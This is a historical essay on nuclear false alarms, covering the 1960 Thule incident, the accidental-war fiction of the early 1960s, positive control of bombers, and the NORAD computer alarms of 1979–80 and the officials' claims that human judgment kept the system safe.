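The number of missiles did not rise steadily from one account to the next. The television version, which Time reviewed in *Actuals*, already had more than a hundred, but Fryklund's article had only one. Fryklund was reporting the Pentagon's reassurances, so the small number may have come from the people with the most reason to keep it small. A single missile is hard to reconcile with the top-level alarm in the official histories.

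The NORAD officers' power grew as the story was retold. In the television version, they could only advise Washington. In the later, popular internet versions, Air Marshal Slemon could order a nuclear strike himself, or had to decide whether to. This change matters more than the missile count because it removes the president and most of the chain of command from the story, making the alarm seem one person's decision away from war.

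Later accounts also described more bomber activity. A 1962 profile in Time described the bombers as "poised on the runways" amid a "frantic flap," and Barasch wrote that aircraft took off. Some of these details may come from a different alarm. SAC did send its bombers to the runways in November 1961, and newspapers had reported it by April 1962, so later writers could easily have combined the two events.

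People also came to use the story differently. By 1962, Edmund Berkeley's *The Computer Revolution* had brought it to readers interested in computers. Borning's later point about the faulty specification hardly depends on how frightened anyone was. *Brightness Falls from the Air*, a chapter of Gregory Rawlins's *Moths to the Flame*, also uses the alarm to argue that large computer systems have become too complex to predict, but it opens by calling October 5, 1960 "almost the last day in history." The argument does not depend on that claim, and Wright, writing for a group that wants American missiles taken off high alert, made the same point about unforeseen faults without it.

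Rawlins also describes visiting business people watching the warning lights "deep under Cheyenne Mountain," which NORAD did not yet occupy. This error is a useful sign that a writer has filled in the scene from later knowledge. But McManus, who had worked on the Thule radar, made the same mistake, so it does not discredit everything else in an account. Rawlins's oddest detail, an iceberg that cut the cable from Greenland, is at least possible. Ray records that Thule's main line to Colorado ran through a submarine cable and that the second main route did not fully work until September 1961. The timing is harder to believe, because the false reports presumably traveled through the same cable and the iceberg would have had to cut it just after they arrived.

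Recent short accounts avoid the mistake about the mountain but make others. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A Rising Moon*, a German foundation's web page, lists the alarm under "Broken Arrow," a term for accidents involving actual weapons, although there were none in this case. History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* describes the missiles as "crossing the Atlantic," but the radar was watching for missiles coming over the Arctic. The foundation and Gulf News both mention the moon rising over Norway, which is roughly the right direction from Thule. History News Network mistakes the direction for a location and says the moon was rising in the Norwegian sky, but it was late evening in Norway and the moon had been up for hours.

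## Was machine-caused war a fallacy?

In the early 1960s, many more people probably learned about accidental nuclear war from fiction than from news reports about the Thule radar. Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) all worked out the story in detail. Burdick and Wheeler, both political scientists, presented their novel as essentially true. The Pentagon denied this, and the philosopher Sidney Hook attacked the book in a 1963 pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. The critics were right about the broken machine in the novel, but they said much less about a president who receives a false warning, and they overestimated how tightly anyone controlled the bombers.

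### What fails in each story

Earlier bestsellers such as *On the Beach* had passed quickly over how their wars began, as Schelling complained. *Red Alert* is almost entirely about the beginning. A dying Air Force general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that the United States must strike first. He sends his bombers under a plan that lets a lower-ranking SAC commander retaliate if an attack has killed the leaders in Washington. Only he knows the recall code, and he kills himself. An officer works out the code from doodles on the general's desk pad, and all the bombers turn back except one with a damaged radio. The president offers to let the Soviet leader destroy Atlantic City if that bomber destroys its target, but it does not.

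In Peter George's novel *Red Alert*, the radio is the only machine that matters. The weakness is a procedure meant to guarantee retaliation, which the general abuses. Schelling considered the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start, though he assumed that George had invented the crucial details about Strategic Air Command.

*Fail-Safe* begins with a false alarm. An unidentified aircraft near Greenland sends American bombers to their "fail-safe" points, where they wait for orders. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, and most of the bombers go home. But an electrical component has failed in a machine at SAC's headquarters, and six bombers receive an attack order with a valid code. Their commander tries to check the order, but Soviet jamming blocks his radio. When the president reaches him, he ignores the recall because he learned in training that the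 enemy might fake one. One bomber gets through to Moscow, and the president has New York destroyed to prove that the attack was a mistake.

Kubrick adapted *Red Alert* as a comedy, with George as a co-writer. The two men also sued over the resemblance between *Fail-Safe* and *Red Alert*, and under the settlement *Dr. Strangelove* opened months before the film of *Fail-Safe*. In *Dr. Strangelove*, General Jack D. Ripper diverts B-52s from airborne alert to attack the Soviet Union, and again one bomber cannot receive the recall order. The film adds a Soviet doomsday device that will destroy life on the Earth's surface if a nuclear weapon hits the Soviet Union, and nobody can switch it off. It is the only machine in the three stories with launch authority. Lindley (2009), in a guide to the film, calls the device unrealistic but suggests thinking of it as the mutual destruction that a real nuclear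 war would have caused. He argues that almost everything else in the film might have happened.

The doomsday device is an exception to Schelling's rule that accidents lead to war only by triggering decisions, because nobody has a decision left to make once the bomb goes off.

In all three stories the Soviet warning of approaching bombers is correct, and the Soviet leader has to judge whether the American president meant to send them. The stories are therefore mostly about losing control of weapons, whereas at Thule the equipment reported an attack that wasn't happening. *Fail-Safe* does include a false alarm, but the officers resolve it correctly.

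### "The laws of probability"

Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their introduction that experts largely agreed that accidental war was possible and that it became more likely as the defense system grew more complex. The accident might not happen as they described, they added, but "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur." Time quoted the passage in a hostile article after the novel had sold 280,000 copies. When the editor Norman Cousins asked Burdick whether such an accident could happen, Burdick said he believed it was "inevitable under the present circumstances" and that he knew of no scientist with direct knowledge of the fail-safe system who wasn't worried.

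The argument from probability needs an assumption that the introduction did not state. If the chance of an accidental war is *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which does approach zero as the years go by. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a century without an accident is about 37 percent. At 0.01 percent a year it is 99 percent, so "ultimately" could mean thousands of years. And the conclusion fails altogether if the risk falls fast enough. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of an accident over all future time would be just under 2 percent.

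Hook's strongest point was that accidental war is not inevitable. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Hook (1964) wrote that he had exposed the novel's claim to "truth" about "the inescapability of accidental war." But such a war may still be much too likely, and his objection does not refute the novelists' weaker claim that an accident was possible. Even the Pentagon conceded this possibility when it called the accident in the novel only "virtually impossible" and spent large sums on better precautions. On the other side, Goldstein and Miller wrote that deterrence theory itself accepted "an arithmetic possibility" of accidental war, because nobody could devise precautions against everything.

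Critics also objected that the novel needed too many things to go wrong. In *How Safe is Fail-Safe?* (Papers Past), a New Zealand newspaper review from July 1963, the reviewer found the run of failures hardly credible and wrote that "the dice are loaded." The objection is partly fair, but some of the events are less coincidental than they look. The squadron commander ignores the recall because SAC has trained him to, so once he has accepted the false order, his refusal to turn back needs no further bad luck. The reviewer also thought that a fatal accident might be more likely in countries with less elaborate controls, where simple human error could cause one.

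### How positive control worked

The Saturday Evening Post began serializing the novel *Fail-Safe* on October 13, 1962. A week later, before the book was in stores, Pentagon officials were explaining to reporters what was wrong with it, according to Realtime 1960s' *Pentagon Denies Possibility of Accidental War* (1962).

Their answer rested on positive control, the official name for the fail-safe procedure. Bombers could take off on warning, or patrol with nuclear weapons aboard, without being committed to an attack. Each flew to a set point and turned back unless its crew received an order to continue. SAC would radio that order on the president's instructions, and the crew had to authenticate the coded message before acting on it. The Air Force film described in History News Network's *Strangelove on the Square* shows a B-52 reaching the set point and continuing only after its crew authenticates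 a "Go Code."

The procedure was in use by the first test of airborne alert in 1958. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) explains that SAC kept in touch with the bombers through frequent radio messages that needed no answer. A different version of these messages would have committed the crews to combat.

Under positive control, if a transmitter or radio fails, the crew hears nothing and goes home. The officials could therefore say that an equipment failure would prevent a bombing rather than cause one, and they were right about failures that caused messages to be lost.

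They were also right that the novel's machine did not exist. According to Time, SAC had no "fail-safe machines" at its headquarters and no black boxes in its cockpits. Someone had to read the coded attack order aloud over the radio, so a burned-out component could not send it. Every pilot had to receive the order, and people at several levels of command had to authenticate it.

But Time also accused the novelists of completely reversing the fail-safe principle, and Hook's defenders made a similar complaint. In an exchange of letters, Stern and Brustein (1964) argued over whether the pamphlet had been worth writing. Kenneth Stern, from Hook's philosophy department, said Hook was correcting the idea that a war might start because the United States lacked a safety precaution that it actually had. This is unfair to the novel, in which bombers do turn back if they hear nothing, and the six that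 go on have received an order that passes their checks.

Positive control protects against missing orders, but only authentication protects against false ones, and its effectiveness depends on the fault. Suppose a valid order contains six characters, each one of 26 letters or 10 digits. Random noise would produce the right sequence about once in 2.2 billion tries. But if a machine stores the real code, a fault can send a valid order just by making the machine transmit at the wrong time. *Fail-Safe* depicts roughly this kind of fault, and in 1979 realistic test data entered NORAD's live warning system in a similar way. SAC was protected in 1962 because people, not a machine, sent the order.

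The procedure also has a weakness that the Pentagon's reply did not mention. Once a crew has accepted an order to attack, it is supposed to continue unless it hears a recall. Before the order, a radio failure would have made the bomber turn back, but afterward it keeps the crew from hearing the recall. George and Kubrick built their endings on this, and Burdick and Wheeler used jamming and distrust to similar effect.

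### Hook's political worry

Hook also thought that fear of accidental war was itself dangerous. In the pamphlet, he warned that if the novel's influence grew and "hysteria" led the United States to cut its defenses, the Communists would become bolder and bargain harder at disarmament talks, expecting frightened Western negotiators to make concessions. The drama critic Robert Brustein, who had mocked the pamphlet in a review of *Dr. Strangelove*, quoted this passage in his reply to a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964). In the book review that he expanded into the pamphlet, Hook wrote that the novel made readers lose sight of a "much greater and more immediate danger" to the free world.

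Hook was also angry about the novel's treatment of the scientists who advised the government. Its villain, Walter Groteschele, is an adviser who argues for preventive war. Time's *Potshots at the Pentagon* called the character a caricature, and Hook thought it wrong to question the patriotism of men who had served "the cause of freedom."

Brustein had a point when he described Hook's forecast as "exaggerated causality based on an elastic if." Hook had criticized the novelists for treating a possible accident as certain, but he based his own long chain of consequences on their readers' fear. Hook also counted Clifton Fadiman, a judge for the Book-of-the-Month Club, among those who vouched for the novel's truth, although in the passage he quoted, Fadiman only called it exciting.

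But Brustein was wrong to say that nobody except Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously. Kirkus Reviews (1962) found "a sense of authenticity" in it, and the Pentagon had thought it worth rebutting. Another article in Time treated the novel's success as evidence of a "deep U.S. dread" of war by mistake. It suggested that the Kennedy administration's plans for a limited response to an attack should ease this fear, because they left a chance to stop a war before it destroyed everything. Hook was right that the novel affected its readers, but Brustein's doubt that their fear weakened American defenses seems justified.

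### Who informs the president?

Positive control made the bombers wait for the president's order, but it could not ensure that the president had good information. A president who believed a false alarm could start a war with an authentic order, because every safeguard between the White House and the bombers was designed to let authentic orders through.

When SAC headquarters lost contact with its warning radars in November 1961, its commander took the silence as a reason to send his bombers toward the runways, whereas a bomber crew that heard nothing was supposed to go home.

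Positive control did help with this problem, because SAC could protect its bombers on a doubtful warning while the president waited for better evidence. The Pentagon stressed that the main purpose of the alert was to get the bombers off the ground, which fits Schelling's case for airborne bombers. But neither the Pentagon's 1962 answer nor the novelists addressed launch on warning, in which nobody can call the missiles back. The novelists' American leaders know early on that no Soviet attack is under way.

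### What the official answer left out

Positive control also carried a risk. If a surprise attack killed the president before anyone gave the order, bombers waiting for it would turn back and the United States might not retaliate. SAC prepared for the loss of its headquarters by keeping a command post in the air from February 1961. Burr describes how the Eisenhower administration had also started a program to delegate the president's decision in advance, for use in an emergency. Some of President Kennedy's advisers feared it would lead to an unauthorized launch.

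The program was among the most closely kept secrets of the Cold War, so the public could not take it into account when officials and defense intellectuals dismissed *Dr. Strangelove* as "impossible," as The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command-and-Control* (2018) recounts. The film's "Plan R" also relies on advance authority but extends it to Ripper, the commander of a single base, whereas the real instructions that historians have described went to top commanders.

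In 1963 and 1964, the Air Force produced a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to answer the novels and films. It showed the underground headquarters, the telephone line that would carry the president's order, and the steps crews took to authenticate the order. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever screened it. He suspects that a film advertising SAC's readiness for nuclear war no longer suited President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted calmer relations with Moscow. The documentary does not mention advance authority or how far a bomber crew could have acted alone.

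The B-52 had no electronic lock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot whose memoir Burr quotes, was amazed in retrospect by the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. Positive control was therefore a rule that crews followed, and nothing in the aircraft enforced it. This supports George and Kubrick, whose wars start with a person who breaks the rules, much better than it supports Burdick and Wheeler.

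This is still only evidence that bomber crews had the opportunity to attack without orders, and none ever did. Shapin (2014) notes that some people think writers have always oversold the danger, since "we're still here." Blair (2014) emphasizes the gap between the official story of firm control and military postures that ran real risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Both can be right. The crews may have been as reliable as the Air Force believed, but officials had told the public that the procedure was what made them reliable.

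## What went wrong at NORAD in 1979 and 1980?

On four days in 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers sent American command posts false reports of a large Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data caused the alarm of November 9, 1979, and a faulty chip probably caused those of May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980. NORAD's equipment supplied the information a president would have used to decide whether to launch, but unlike the broken machine in *Fail-Safe*, it could not order an attack.

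### Simulated missiles on live screens

The computers, the 427M system, had come into service in 1979, and engineers were still testing software for them. The U.S. Space Force describes the November test as a simulation of World War III that was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated launches appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

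The fullest official account is a memo that Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wrote for President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, whose military assistant he was. Together with a short entry in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it gives this sequence:

- At the first alarm, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles. The staff could not tell at once that it was false, and they began the alerting and checking procedures for a real attack.
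- Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct lines from the sensors did not match the warning. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally and had detected nothing. NORAD's staff noticed inconsistencies at about the same time.
- After three minutes, the test data stopped.
- In less than six minutes, a Threat Assessment Conference, which a Pentagon duty officer had called, judged the warning false.
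- After eight minutes, NORAD stated its confidence that no attack was under way.

Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from software for testing the 427M computers and moved "inexplicably" to the regular warning display. NORAD investigated for four months, with a board like those that investigate aircraft accidents. In a March 1980 letter in the Archive's collection, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that the board could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure.

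Such a mistake was possible because the test computer was connected to the main one, which gave simulated messages a path to the live displays. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. Brown told the president that he had eliminated the risk of a repetition by forbidding anyone to connect the two computers without advance coordination and warning. In a note reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened.

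In March 1980, test data twice passed for real data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, the computer at a new radar site on the West Coast treated a simulated target as a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during another test, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Two Pentagon memos from March 7 differ on whether the operator or the people giving the instructions made the mistake. In both cases NORAD recognized the error immediately and no forces reacted. For the second test, NORAD had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, turned on warning lights and kept a telephone line open to all the users, whereas in November 1979 its staff had to work out for themselves that they were looking at a test.

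### Did NORAD conclude that an attack was under way?

In its headline for a later collection of these documents, the National Security Archive wrote that NORAD concluded "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Taken literally, this means that NORAD endorsed the warning two minutes after the conference had dismissed it.

The headline is probably missing the word "no." The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD was confident that *no* attack was under way. That fits the other evidence much better. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they saw a very high probability of a false warning almost from the start. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to NATO, says that all the commands identified the data as false in less than six minutes. Nobody called a Missile Attack Conference, as someone should have if NORAD had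 believed the attack was real.

The figures of six and eight minutes differ because Brown measured the time to the conference's judgment, while the Foundation measured the time to NORAD's formal statement. They may also have counted from slightly different moments.

Before the alarm ended, NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says instead that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

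Brown had an interest in making the episode look harmless. But he was writing a top-secret memo to the president, and he admitted in it that the launches of the fighters and the command post needed correcting. Bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980, and The New York Times reported at the time that missile crews had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists may have combined the two alarms.

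The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained in his *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979) that such an error would cause any leader "extreme anxiety" and that, according to reports, nobody had informed the president, the secretary of defense or any other responsible official. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* (1979), Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the United States officially replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." But Brezhnev seems to have been right about the president. Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the alarm was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

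### May 28 and June 3, 1980

The first alarm of 1980 came on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display at the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began looking for the cause. These details come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo that Brown sent President Carter on June 7.

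The June 3 alarm was longer and more confusing. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from Brown's memo, the Hart and Goldwater report, and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The hours in the NORAD paper do not match Washington time, so Podvig took the hour from the Hart and Goldwater report and most of the minutes from the NORAD paper.

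| Washington time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 a.m. | Pentagon: missiles that posed no threat, for a few seconds | No action |
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD: nothing | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a missile |
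| 2:29 | SAC: the display cleared at about this time | Crews stopped their engines but stayed in the aircraft |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterward: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
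| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the warning. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The claim that 220 missiles had already landed was especially easy to reject at the Pentagon, which would have been an obvious target.

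A fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection says that the president's airborne command post at Andrews taxied into position for takeoff. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told it to hold. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, and stayed in the air for several hours. Brown's memo explains that the Pacific Command launched it because someone had called a Threat Assessment Conference, although the National Security Archive called the reasons for the launch mysterious in 2012. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference to end the incident, but Podvig considers that explanation too generous.

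### June 6

After the alarm of June 3, NORAD changed its software so that the computer would detect a repeat of the error and stop the message. It also returned the computers to their June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of June 6, the fault returned, and the new software did not stop it.

SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference. NORAD said immediately that it had no confidence in the warning, and the conference ended about four minutes after the first display. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the start. The president's airborne command post did not move this time, according to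 the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Even the starting time is uncertain. Hart and Goldwater put it at 3:38 p.m. in Washington. The NORAD paper gives the time as 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if NORAD was using Greenwich time.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which lacked some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts kept a telephone line open at all times. Under new rules, SAC would prepare its forces only if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct lines confirmed it. The procedures were reviewed with the other commands in a conference call on June 13. The government released *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense report on that call, in January 2025 but still withheld the procedures.

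Odom argued for an outside commission in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo he wrote to Brzezinski within days of the alarm. He thought the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problem alone. He also wanted forces and a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD."

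### How zeros became missiles

The 1980 fault was in a multiplexer, a small computer that put results from NORAD's main computers into messages for SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate center and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. The main computers worked correctly. NORAD had two channels for these messages, and the faulty one, channel B, was operating at the time.

The multiplexer sent messages continuously so that the command posts could tell their lines were working. These line-test messages had the same form as an attack warning, except with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When a chip in the multiplexer failed, it changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, in different places and in messages to different command posts. As a result, SAC's screen could show 200 missiles while the Pentagon's showed none.

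NORAD's own display stayed clear because its data bypassed the multiplexer. NORAD's officers could truthfully tell SAC that they had no sign of an attack, but they could not see the messages that were alarming SAC. In November 1979, by contrast, the false data had also appeared on NORAD's screen.

A simple error check could have caught most of the altered digits. Computers commonly represent a decimal digit with four bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other. The sender can add a fifth bit, called a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even:

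| Digit sent | Bits sent, with parity bit | Bits received | Digit displayed | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 0 | 0010 0 | 2 | 1 (odd) | Receiver rejects it |
| 0 | 0000 0 | 0110 0 | 6 | 2 (even) | Receiver accepts it |
| 0 | 0000 0 | 1001 0 | 9 | 2 (even) | Receiver accepts it |

A parity check misses an error when an even number of bits change, because the number of 1s stays even. A single parity bit for the whole count would therefore be weaker than one for each digit. It would catch 200, which has one wrong bit, but miss 220 and 2,020, which have two.

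Podvig points out that a chip inserting 2s does not fully explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on May 28 or the 6 missiles displayed on June 6. If NORAD's messages used a common binary code for digits, turning a 0 into a 9 or a 6 required two wrong bits, so a parity bit for each digit would have missed exactly these two errors. Either the chip could fail in more than one way, or something else was also wrong.

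A checksum would have caught those two as well. Suppose the sender adds up the digits and sends the last digit of the total along with the message. For 0000 the checksum is 0. A receiver that gets 9000 with a checksum of 0 calculates 9 and rejects the message, and it rejects 0006 and 2020 in the same way. This simple checksum fails if the message contains five false 2s, because they add up to 10. A cyclic redundancy check is much less likely to miss an error. The sender treats the message as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number under special rules, and sends the remainder for the receiver to compare with its own result.

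The check also has to begin before the point of failure. If the multiplexer had calculated the parity bit after the chip had changed the digit, the bit would have matched the false 2 and the receiver would have accepted it. The main computer had the correct zeros, so it needed to calculate the bit, and SAC's computer needed to check it.

Any error checking then in place evidently did not stop the chip's false counts in May and June. Hart and Goldwater list parity and cyclic redundancy checks among the improvements NORAD made afterward, and describe them as extending checking from one end of the line to the other. NORAD also changed the line-test message so it no longer contained missile counts, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

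The chip, a type 74175 costing 46 cents, was probably the cause. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and concluded that the tarnish had not contributed to the failure. A team from Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had caused the June alarms. But in July Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The fault may have been intermittent, which would also explain why it disappeared for days at a time.

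### Three minutes or 32?

Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that the alarms of June 3 and 6 had each lasted about three minutes. According to Brown's memo of June 7, 32 minutes passed between the first false display on June 3 and the end of the conference. Both figures describe real intervals, but the June 3 alarm lasted longer than three minutes.

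*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a second memo to the president, explains the short figure. Brown wrote that the right people in the command centers recognized the false warning within two to three minutes. That agrees with NORAD's report at 2:28, three minutes after SAC's display first showed missiles. Bartholomew, or whoever briefed him, seems to have confused the time taken to recognize the error with the time taken to end the alert, which would also explain his figure for June 6.

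The second memo suggested points for answering questions about the alarms, so it emphasized how quickly they were recognized as false. Brown's first memo is a better record of events. It was secret, and in it he admitted that the alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system," while asking for repairs with "a minimum of publicity." It still oversimplifies the night by omitting that SAC's display cleared and crews stopped their engines within minutes, before the false counts returned.

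### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates's memoir contains the best-known story about these alarms. Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles are on their way. Brzezinski decides to wait for confirmation before calling the president, and tells Odom to make sure that SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls back to say that the number is now 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski plans to call Carter, Odom calls a third time and says that other warning systems show no launches.

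Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which would place the call on November 9, 1979. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* describes a 2013 interview in which Brzezinski gave the date as November 19, 1979, but there was no known alarm that day. The hour is a bigger problem, because the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of mishaps puts the start of the November 9 alarm at 8:50 in the morning. If that is Colorado time, it was 10:50 in Washington, and Odom would probably not have needed to wake anyone.

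June 3, 1980, fits the story better. The alarm began at 2:25 a.m. in Washington and lasted long enough for several calls. The false counts of 200, 220 and 2,020 are also closer to Gates's numbers than November's 1,400 missiles. The National Security Archive quotes Odom's comment that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it "eerie," so he was certainly listening that night. If the story is about June, Gates or Brzezinski probably added the explanation for the more famous November alarm to it.

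Odom had already been through a similar alarm on October 3, 1979, when a West Coast radar misidentified an old rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him on a conference call at 4 a.m. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system," and he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered adding Brzezinski to the call but decided against it when no second radar confirmed the missile. Since Odom was telling Brzezinski about a call he had missed, this cannot have been the famous one, although it may have affected how the two men remembered that call.

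None of the declassified memos mentions a call to Brzezinski during an alarm. The day after the June 3 alarm, Brzezinski wrote to President Carter to answer his question about whether the two computer systems were connected (*Missile Warning Incident*, 1980). He did not mention having been woken, though he might have left it out because the president already knew. But the suspense in Gates's version is hard to fit into the timeline. NORAD had reported that its sensors were clear by 2:28 and judged the information false by 2:40. If Odom joined only when the Threat Assessment Conference began at 2:49, he would have been passing on a report of an attack that NORAD had already dismissed.

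## Did human judgment make the system safe?

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officials argued that the warning system was safe because people had recognized every false warning and no computer could act alone. They were right about what happened, but the officers had working sensors that contradicted the false data, so the alarms show much less about how people would judge without good evidence. Investigators for Congress also found that the officers relied on computers that had never been suited to the job.

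### The official argument

In the November 1979 memo that Odom forwarded, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote that the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes" and that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. In his cover note, Brzezinski told President Carter that Brown thought the system had been "vindicated." In June 1980, the Soviet ambassador asked about the latest alarms. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie replied that false signals posed no danger of war because of the "interposition of human judgment."

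The fullest version came from Hart and Goldwater, whom the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command center, and committee staff went to SAC. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only computers can combine data from sensors around the world in time, and such a complex system will make some errors.
2. At every step, trained people judge what the data mean.
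3. Only those people can order a response.
4. In June 1980 the equipment produced false information, and people recognized it before anyone did anything irrevocable.

The senators concluded that "the total system worked properly" and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

Earlier alarms seemed to support them. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of the warnings. This count must leave out many smaller errors. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these cases before June 1980. At that rate there would have been dozens since 1960. Podvig notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that it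 is unclear who classified such cases as random failures, or how.

In the public talking points he sent Carter on June 13, 1980, Brown expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch "all" false alerts, whatever their cause. The June alarms were weak evidence for such a broad claim because they were unusually easy to recognize as false.

### How the officers knew

Officers recognized the June data as false by three signs: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed an illogical pattern, and the numbers differed between command posts. The first sign was hard to overlook because, according to Brown's June 7 memo in the Department of Defense files, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computers' missile counts. Duty officers therefore suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

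All three signs were present because the faulty chip altered messages at random after the sensors and main computers had done their work. Other alarms left fewer clues:

- The old rocket body of October 1979 produced a launch report from a real sensor, so officers had to wait to see whether another would confirm it.
- The simulated attack of November 1979 looked more plausible and appeared at several command posts at once, which left the sensors' direct lines as the best evidence against it.
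- The four Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, and officers had to judge where one of them was going.

If several sensors had made the same mistake, or the direct lines had failed, officers might have had none of the three signs.

Redundancy as well as judgment therefore helped expose the June alarms as false. Brown said much the same in November, crediting the separate paths by which warnings reached the command posts. A computer could also have compared the 200 missiles on NORAD's line with none on the sensors' lines. People were more useful for noticing absurdities that nobody had programmed a computer to look for, such as 220 missiles that had supposedly landed without an explosion.

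SAC's duty officer had little room for judgment in the first minutes. Podvig describes the officer as free to decide whether to alert the bomber crews. But the instructions that Hart and Goldwater described required an alert at any indication of an attack, so whoever wrote the instructions had already made that decision.

### Confusion, checklists and ignored alarms

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false. They wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if it had come while everyone was looking for the source of stray data. They were not worried that the confusion might lead to a mistaken launch.

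This led the senators to question the checklists. Under the pressure of a real attack, officers would need steps worked out calmly in advance. But a checklist helps only in situations its writers imagined, and they probably had not imagined a screen on which missiles kept appearing and disappearing. The senators asked whether training gave officers a good balance between following the checklist and using their own judgment, but did not answer the question.

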